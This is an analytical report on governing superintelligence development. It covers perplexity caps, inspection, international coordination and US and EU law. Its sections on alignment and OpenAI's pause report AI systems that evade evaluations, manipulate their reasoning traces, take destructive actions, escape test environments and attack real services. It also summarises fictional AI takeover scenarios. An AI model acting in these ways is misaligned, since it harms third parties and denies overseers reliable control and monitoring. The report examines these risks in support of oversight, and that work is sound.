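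Power could become concentrated if one company, state or branch of government became able to vastly out-think the others, because they could no longer restrain it. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rival when its research becomes ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the leader's starting point, the leader has made further progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. A state could turn a small military lead into a decisive one in the same way, and rivals who saw this coming might attack first. Within a country, anyone who seizes power needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI that could do their jobs would remove much of that check.

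AI may become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Capable models could also spread quickly enough that no one gets far ahead, which would reduce one danger but increase another by putting dangerous abilities in more hands.

### Solved alignment

Altman put alignment first in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wants a robust guarantee that AI systems will act on what people collectively want over the long term. His example of misaligned AI is a social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling even when, on reflection, they would rather do something else. In 2023, OpenAI described how to make superintelligence safe as an open research question.

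In the September 2026 essay "An Alien Mind", Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Developers check for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. GPT-6 Astra can manipulate this text, and models can now complete some multi-step tasks without writing any. Pachocki therefore expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident people are in their monitoring.

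This condition is hard to meet because nobody can fully test a solution on systems that don't exist yet. More capable AI might also be the best tool for finding a solution. Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people need them to build defences. Kahn calls this circular because it relies on more powerful AI to counter the dangers of powerful AI. It would not be circular if a model that people trust could help them check a slightly stronger one before anyone trained the next. But that requires a trustworthy model to start from, and safety research that speeds up as much as the rest of AI research.

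Alignment alone may not be enough. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". People can't correct a system's decisions if they can't tell which ones are mistakes.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a different reason in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They reject the view that humanity either fails at alignment and loses everything, or succeeds and lets AI solve all its other problems. An aligned superintelligence could still help whoever controls it take over. People would also have to decide what rights digital beings should have and who owns resources in space.

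Some of these problems can wait for advice from a superintelligence, but others will arise before that advice exists, or become harder to solve in the meantime. For example, countries might agree to share power while none of them knows which will lead in AI, but a country that is clearly ahead would have much less reason to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to start preparing now.

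### Limits on pace

Slowing AI progress would give safety researchers and public institutions time to catch up. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government in July 2026 to help build tools to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei and Pachocki both signed. Pachocki later wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

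Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require good monitoring of automated research before a company expands it, or cap how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Governments could also work with data centres on ways to pause particular AI research jobs without switching off everything else.

The main drawback of delay is that people would wait longer for the benefits, including new medical treatments. How much delay is worth accepting depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose superintelligence would bring a century of equally large annual benefits, and a catastrophe would destroy all of them. A one-year delay loses 1% of the total, so it is worthwhile overall if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. But someone who dies in that year of a disease that AI could have cured gets nothing in return.

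A company that slows down alone may also lose its lead to a less careful rival. According to Constantin, this is why OpenAI wants shared rules. OpenAI says pausing work on its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost".

### A limit based on perplexity

A cap on capability requires a measure of capability, and OpenAI has proposed perplexity. Suppose a model reads the line of code "return total / count", one token at a time, and gives these probabilities to the tokens that actually come next:

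| Token | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| return | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| total | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| / | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| count | 0.125 | 2.08 |

The average of the last column, about 1.21, is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. The perplexity is e^1.21, or about 3.4, so the model did as well as if it had chosen among 3.4 equally likely tokens each time.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from training it to predict better, and that other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2. He doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, but expects models to become harder to monitor and more aware of when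 people are testing them.

He therefore proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross them until their ability to monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought. They may not have much time to agree. At the recent rate of improvement that Cotra and Denain report, 0.156 a year, a model series would cross the whole window from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks. At the rate before 2026, it would have taken eleven months.

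Altman and Brockman built on this proposal eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Besides limits relative to human ability, they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But they didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair for now, since a limit with no number and no enforcer doesn't restrict anyone, though OpenAI presents the proposal as a starting point.

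Perplexity does have advantages. A limit on training compute would miss the better algorithms that have driven much of the recent progress, whereas perplexity captures their effect on a model's first stage of training, whether people or AI systems found them.

Kaplan replied in December by publishing Anthropic's own curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, and he notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports Kaplan's concern that a limit would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning. As an example of what loss leaves out, Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the best models have gained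 about 15 points a year, the difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

A cap in 2023 might have had little effect for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's models had similar perplexity from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though reasoning models arrived in between. Perplexity has dropped sharply since GPT-5.2, so a cap would restrict more today. Ivanov estimates from models with downloadable weights that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, with a range of 35% to 75% of the current speed remaining. Ivanov warns that the leading companies' models may behave differently, especially if a cap led them to put more effort into later training.

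That shift would have its own risks, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high score, which can include cheating. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. These could then probably build even smarter systems without breaking the cap.

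Larsen and his co-authors show that a company could easily cheat on the measure, for example by training a model never to write the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick and could look for subtler ones by reading the training code and by training the model a little more to bring out hidden abilities. Cheating would be harder to judge if the company had switched to a training method that doesn't predict the next token.

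Comparing companies is difficult even if they are honest. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's software splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. The one that treats the word as a single token has a perplexity of 16, while the one that splits it into two has a perplexity per token of 4, though both predict the word equally well. Measuring the loss per character on a shared text would fix most of this problem, and Larsen and his co-authors think a third party could prepare such a text fairly easily.

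Kaplan also warns, according to Lorica, that companies could use a slowdown to find better training methods. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a company could get about 2.4 times as much out of the same compute after a six-month pause. Progress could then jump almost back to the old trend, or a rival could steal the methods. Larsen and his co-authors would therefore prefer to restrict research on training algorithms too. They still support the cap, because the extra time is valuable and companies could improve the rules later.

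Perplexity doesn't provide the comparison with people that Altman and Brockman want. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of that time. By this measure, AI surpassed humans years ago, so a limit "relative to people" would need another scale. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, doubts that one can exist, since nobody has established that intelligence comes in amounts. A safety limit needs a measure that gives warning before the danger arrives, even if it doesn't measure intelligence exactly. Nobody yet knows whether perplexity can do this, so it is better used as one warning sign among several.

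### Coordination between companies and states

In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested two ways to coordinate. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or developers could agree on an annual limit on capability growth, backed by a new organisation. Altman and Pachocki have since called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. OpenAI also wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

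Chan and colleagues also recommend smaller steps. Countries could tell each other about incidents and early warning signs, and run war games in which an intelligence explosion begins. Such exercises might make one government less likely to mistake another's research project for preparation for an attack.

The usual objection to an agreement is that rivals will cheat. The 2023 post suggested tracking compute and electricity, which are easier to see than software. But this method becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the compute threshold and watch many more data centres, or find ways to monitor the research itself. An agreement is therefore easier to verify if it starts early.

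### Outside inspection

In 2023, OpenAI proposed an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency would cover any project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict how widely companies deployed them. Companies would first follow the agency's requirements voluntarily, and individual countries would then adopt them. Smaller models would be exempt from licences and audits.

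Chan and colleagues make inspection their first priority, ahead of steering an intelligence explosion and preparing for its effects. AI companies use new models in their own research before selling them, so an intelligence explosion could start without outsiders knowing. Governments would need to know how much of the research AI performs, how quickly algorithms improve, who oversees the AI systems and what has gone wrong. To estimate whether progress will accelerate, they would also need to know how companies divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. The closest precedents for this kind of inspection are American nuclear inspectors and banking supervisors.

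Some companies accept part of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its compute.

Companies object that inspectors could leak valuable methods, which would speed up their rivals. That justifies limiting what inspectors publish, but not what they see. If inspectors find something alarming, a public report informs voters and governments, but only an agency with legal powers can stop a training run. Pachocki wants the companies' own safety frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

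### Shared benefits and a public say

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman's next condition after alignment was to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, as summarised by Brave New Coin, proposed a national fund that would give every American a financial stake in AI's growth.

Such a fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. If it held $1 trillion for 340 million people and earned 5% a year, each person would receive about $150 a year. Paying each person $15,000 a year would require about $100 trillion. That might be possible if AI made the economy many times larger, but the fund would do little for someone who lost a job before then. Fortune (2026) reported that some critics called OpenAI's ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought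 the paper was a real improvement on earlier, vaguer ones and liked its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. But he also pointed to lobbying efforts led by OpenAI executives.

Sharing money does not necessarily share power, because whoever pays an income can stop paying it. Wide access to AI gives people more independence, but it also helps people who want to cause harm. OpenAI says that "no one company or oligopoly" should control the economy, but also that the balance is wrong if any individual can easily harm thousands of people. A possible compromise is to give everyone capable assistants while restricting the few abilities that could cause mass harm, such as designing pathogens.

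OpenAI also wanted people around the world to set the limits within which AI systems operate democratically, with individual users free to choose within those limits. It admitted in 2023 that it didn't know how to organise this. Altman repeated in 2025 that society should start discussing the limits soon. In November 2026, he and Brockman left society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

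Public decisions are slow, and a national vote gives no say to people in other countries, who would share the risks. To deal with the slowness, Chan and colleagues propose preparing policies in advance and activating them as evidence emerges. But the public has a real say only if it can refuse, and a company that promises consultation while continuing to build doesn't offer that choice.

### Should anyone build it?

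In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed it, and early signatories included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Opponents can object that researchers may never reach a consensus, so the ban could become permanent. Supporters could answer that if experts still disagree about whether a technology might kill everyone, that is a good reason not to build it.

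Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that any superintelligence made with methods like today's would kill everyone, whoever built it. Training selects for a model's behavior without specifying its goals. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having children, yet humans invented contraception. A model could likewise behave well in training because of goals that lead to different behavior once it has more power. Developers learn from failures in ordinary engineering, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody to try again.

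The comparison with evolution has limits. Developers can inspect a model, test it in artificial situations and retrain it, none of which evolution could do with humans. Today's assistants also follow instructions most of the time. But good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if models can tell they are being tested, which Pachocki expects to happen more often. The argument gives a reason to stop even to someone who thinks disaster is merely likely, though it doesn't prove that disaster is certain.

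OpenAI argued in 2023 that stopping the development of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the benefits are huge, the cost of building it falls every year and more groups are trying. Stopping them all, it said, might take a global surveillance system, and even that could fail. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but it also applies to OpenAI's own proposal for a worldwide cap on capability growth, which would require much the same monitoring of chips and research. If governments can build an agency strong enough to enforce the cap, it could probably enforce a temporary halt as well.

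Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could restrain each other without first agreeing on a treaty. If one country tried to dominate through AI, rivals would sabotage its projects, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

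Nuclear deterrence works partly because missile launches are easy to detect. A software breakthrough inside an existing data centre is much easier to hide, and a government that strikes too early could start a war over an ordinary research project. Hidden progress also makes the threat less credible. Still, fear of sabotage could lead governments to accept inspections to convince rivals that they were not racing. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries make clear whether and how they would deter others from rapidly expanding automated research.

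Strong controls could concentrate power. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows AI research at every company except a favoured one. An agency that decided who may train advanced AI would also be a target for anyone who wanted to control the technology. Chan and colleagues suggest safeguards that include publishing information about the AI systems governments use, requiring those systems to follow the law, and giving citizens AI tools to help them detect and challenge abuses. Courts and legislatures would have to adopt such tools before the executive became much more capable than they were.

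### Two endings and a plan

The scenario *AI 2027* shows how much could depend on a single decision. Evidence emerges that Agent-4, the fictional company OpenBrain's most advanced AI, is misaligned, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, they continue because China is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it and gains the trust of people in power, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

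In the other ending, the committee slows development, investigates Agent-4 and shuts it down. The company then builds systems whose reasoning people can read and reaches superintelligence that does what its controllers want. People become very rich, but a small group controls the most powerful technology ever made. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't recommend this path, and it would not meet Altman's condition that no person, company or country should hold too much power.

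Both endings are fiction, so they aren't evidence that a few months' delay would save humanity. But they show that the committee makes its choice late, when a rival is close behind and the AI under suspicion is already doing the research. In 2026 several of the same forecasters published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Chan and colleagues cite to support verifiable international agreements and joint deterrence. Governments would have to put both in place well before any company had an AI like Agent-4.

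## Are those conditions being met?

As of December 2026, companies and governments have not fully met any of the conditions. Inspection has advanced the most, because Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Alignment is still unsolved. OpenAI's best-known pause lasted two weeks, and neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that limits how fast AI may improve.

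### Alignment

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that "alignment is not solved". They work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release. The institute tracks monitorability, which is how likely it is that someone will catch an agent doing something undesirable. In May it predicted that catching such behaviour would get harder. By December its tests showed that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had expected. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that developers should not give up the ability to scrutinise their models in exchange for extra capability.

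One reason for the decline is that models often suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. For Mythos Preview, which was released in April, Anthropic's figure was about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two figures come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't show how large the increase was.

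A model can suspect a test and still behave as it always does, but testers can't easily tell whether its suspicion changed its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. Testers will see misbehaviour in about 7% of cases if the model suspects a test 29% of the time, but in only 0.4% if it suspects one 96% of the time. The model will look almost 18 times safer without having improved.

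This makes good results hard to interpret. Help Net Security reported in November that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement if it carries over to real use. But Mythos 5.2's outputs also mentioned a suspected test more often than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

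More realistic tests would help. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains that models can recognise a test from inconsistent data or tool responses. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour.

A model that mistakes the real world for a simulation is also dangerous, because it may attack real systems. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic searched its transcripts for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found none as serious.

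But mistaken beliefs don't explain every case. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5, it found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated it represented these actions as transgressive. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how UK AISI lost control of a cybersecurity evaluation in which its agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

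In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but was less confident in it than in February, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR had already concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report didn't adequately support a rating of "very low".

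The same August report disclosed that, through ordinary human error, the filters that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Outside assessors have also found gaps in company monitoring. A safety method that works in principle doesn't protect anyone if the company forgets to switch it on, so a rating of "low" depends on the assumption that such mistakes are rare.

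### OpenAI's pause

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also broken into four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Other research continued, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

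OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. A company that didn't take the risk seriously would be unlikely to accept these burdens. But Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, didn't join the slowdown, saying it did not need to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

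On 7 August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, and restricted work on the model to more secure systems. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, according to figures it published. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

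These percentages imply that the total fell by just over 2%. If Astra-class models used 100 units before the cut, they lost 59.2. The other models gained 85% of that, or about 50 units. That was a 17.2% increase for them, so they must have been using about 293 before. The total therefore fell from 393 units to 384.

A limit on one model can reduce the danger from that model, which was the purpose of OpenAI's restrictions. But it is a poor way to slow a company, because chips are valuable and researchers will use them for something else. A rule meant to slow AI progress would have to cover all of a company's research computing, or the capability of every model it trains. A rule that covers only one company has a similar weakness, because competitors may get the chips that company can't use.

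The evidence comes from a single week at one company, and some of the increase for other models might have happened anyway. Chip allocation also doesn't measure progress directly. If experiments on older models teach researchers less than experiments on Astra, the restrictions slowed OpenAI by more than 2%. They didn't delay Astra for long, though. According to Kahn, OpenAI had begun to release Astra, its first model with a "critical" cybersecurity rating, by early September, about a month after the evidence appeared.

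### Evaluators inside the companies

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR employees had been given access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations that study AI behaviour: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

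How much a redaction matters depends on what it hides. METR said that its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's later assessment of the pace of research at the company. Outsiders can tell these two cases apart only because METR told them. Delays also matter more than they used to. By the time a finding appears three months late, the length of tasks that AI models can complete has nearly doubled.

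Comparing embedded evaluators to bank examiners is too generous in one respect, because bank examiners have legal powers and don't need the bank's invitation. Kahn reported evidence that a separate group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, and that OpenAI hadn't disclosed this. Embedded evaluators make such an omission more likely to come out, but only if it involves something the company lets them examine.

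The American government is pushing more companies to accept outside checks. On 3 December, its AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of an earlier, non-binding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

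Auditors hired by the company they audit have a reason not to upset it, a familiar problem in financial auditing. The arrangement could still be useful if their findings go to the government as well as the company's board.

### What the laws require

The White House has so far preferred agreements to regulation. An executive order in June created a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and explicitly ruled out mandatory approval, The Decoder reported. In September, President Trump signed another order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), though the new name has no bearing on whether any system is superintelligent. At the order's unveiling, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry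 accord*.

Binding rules for the most advanced models come from American states and the European Union. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, amended to follow the same model, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice details how they can comply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, despite the political shift against regulation.

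Three proposals in the US Congress would go further. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| Rule | Main requirement | In force in December 2026? | Does it reach AI used only inside a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Yes | Partly; large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state summaries |
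| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | No, from 1 January 2027 | Partly, in a similar way |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | Yes, for general-purpose models | Unclear if nobody outside ever gets the model |
| EU code of practice | Detailed steps for complying with the Act | Yes, but voluntary | Partly, through risk assessment during development |
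| FRONTIER Act | Checks by independent organisations | No | No binding federal safety standards for any use |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | No | Approval is tied to release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators in companies, safety standards, liability for harm | No, a discussion draft | Yes; evaluators would test models before internal use |

Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with pace. It would let CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop them, such as computing power. Limits on inputs could avoid the problem seen with OpenAI's chips. CAISI could also require a specified level of meaningful human oversight, which Hashim thinks would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

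Hashim describes the MONITOR Act's approval system as formalising what the administration already does, even though the June scheme is voluntary. This suggests that the administration's reviews carry more weight in practice than they do on paper.

The state laws' duties for individual models may not cover some of the most capable ones. Both laws define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and by Kaplan's account most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. The laws also count computing power used for later modifications, so a model's total could be higher than Kaplan's figure. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model that falls below it.

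### Research that the rules don't reach

An intelligence explosion would begin with AI used only inside a company, where the law is weakest. Chan and colleagues note that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. They also conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal use or don't specify what companies must measure.

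In a January 2026 paper, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper identified three gaps in the oversight of AI that companies deploy internally. Some rules don't make clear whether they cover internal systems. Others check a system at one moment, although a company may keep changing the version its researchers use. Regulators also know far less than the company does about the systems it is running. California's quarterly summaries reduce this last problem, but the company writes them.

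Better measurements could help. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work for fewer people to review, or narrow it by giving reviewers better tools. No single number captures the gap, so they suggest several measures, such as how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and how often it tries to subvert its instructions. A rise in both high-stakes use and undetected errors would be more worrying than a rise in either alone. Companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish industry totals.

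The laws also differ in what they count as an incident. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws include cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal law from June, left such cases out. According to DLA Piper (2026), the draft could also have overridden three state laws on frontier developers. The three newer proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

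### International agreement

International coordination is even further behind. Pachocki wrote in September that it "needs to become a top priority for governments around the world", which suggests that it was not one yet. CSIS notes that international AI meetings have moved away from safety and towards investment, adoption and national sovereignty.

The United States and China have shown that they can agree on a narrow principle. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers one use of AI and does not limit how capable either country's systems may become. It also came without inspections, which a limit on capability would need because both sides would have a strong reason to cheat.

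Mauricio Baker and colleagues studied how such a limit could work in a 2025 report for RAND, a research organisation. They consider rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. Inspectors could rely on security features in the chips, separate devices that monitor the chips from outside, and people, such as protected whistleblowers. Using several methods matters because a country that defeats one could still be caught by another. These methods might let inspectors confirm that a data centre is doing what its owner declared, or that a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely.

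OpenAI's August figures show how hard this would be. An inspector who could see only how busy the chips were would have seen a change of about 2%, even though work on Astra had fallen by more than half. To check a limit on a particular model, inspectors need to know what the chips are running, which companies and armies most want to keep secret. Much of the monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined attempt to fool it. Baker and colleagues also warn that it would need safeguards against abuse.

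### Will the rules arrive in time?

Congress is slow even when members of both parties want a law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, was one of the FRONTIER Act's leaders when it began in July, but he has not formally joined the revised version. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

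Even if the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in its first month, which would be extraordinarily fast, most of its measures would take effect 18 months later, around July 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, they would improve as much in those 18 months as they would have in about three years at the old pace.

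The same law would look early to someone with a later forecast. If superintelligence arrives in December 2032, 3,000 days after Altman's 2024 essay, the regulator would have more than four years to learn its job. European experience suggests it would need that time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later, more than five years after the proposal.

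A poll for Hashim's publication, Transformer, found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown, but that president won't take office until January 2029. OpenAI says that whether to continue towards rapid self-improvement must depend on "informed democratic choices", but so far it has continued without them. The three federal proposals are about safety, so they would do little to share the financial gains.

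The SAFE AI Act would almost at once give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work. But most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later, so for much of that time the Secretary might have to decide when to use the power based on information from the companies themselves or from evaluators they invited.
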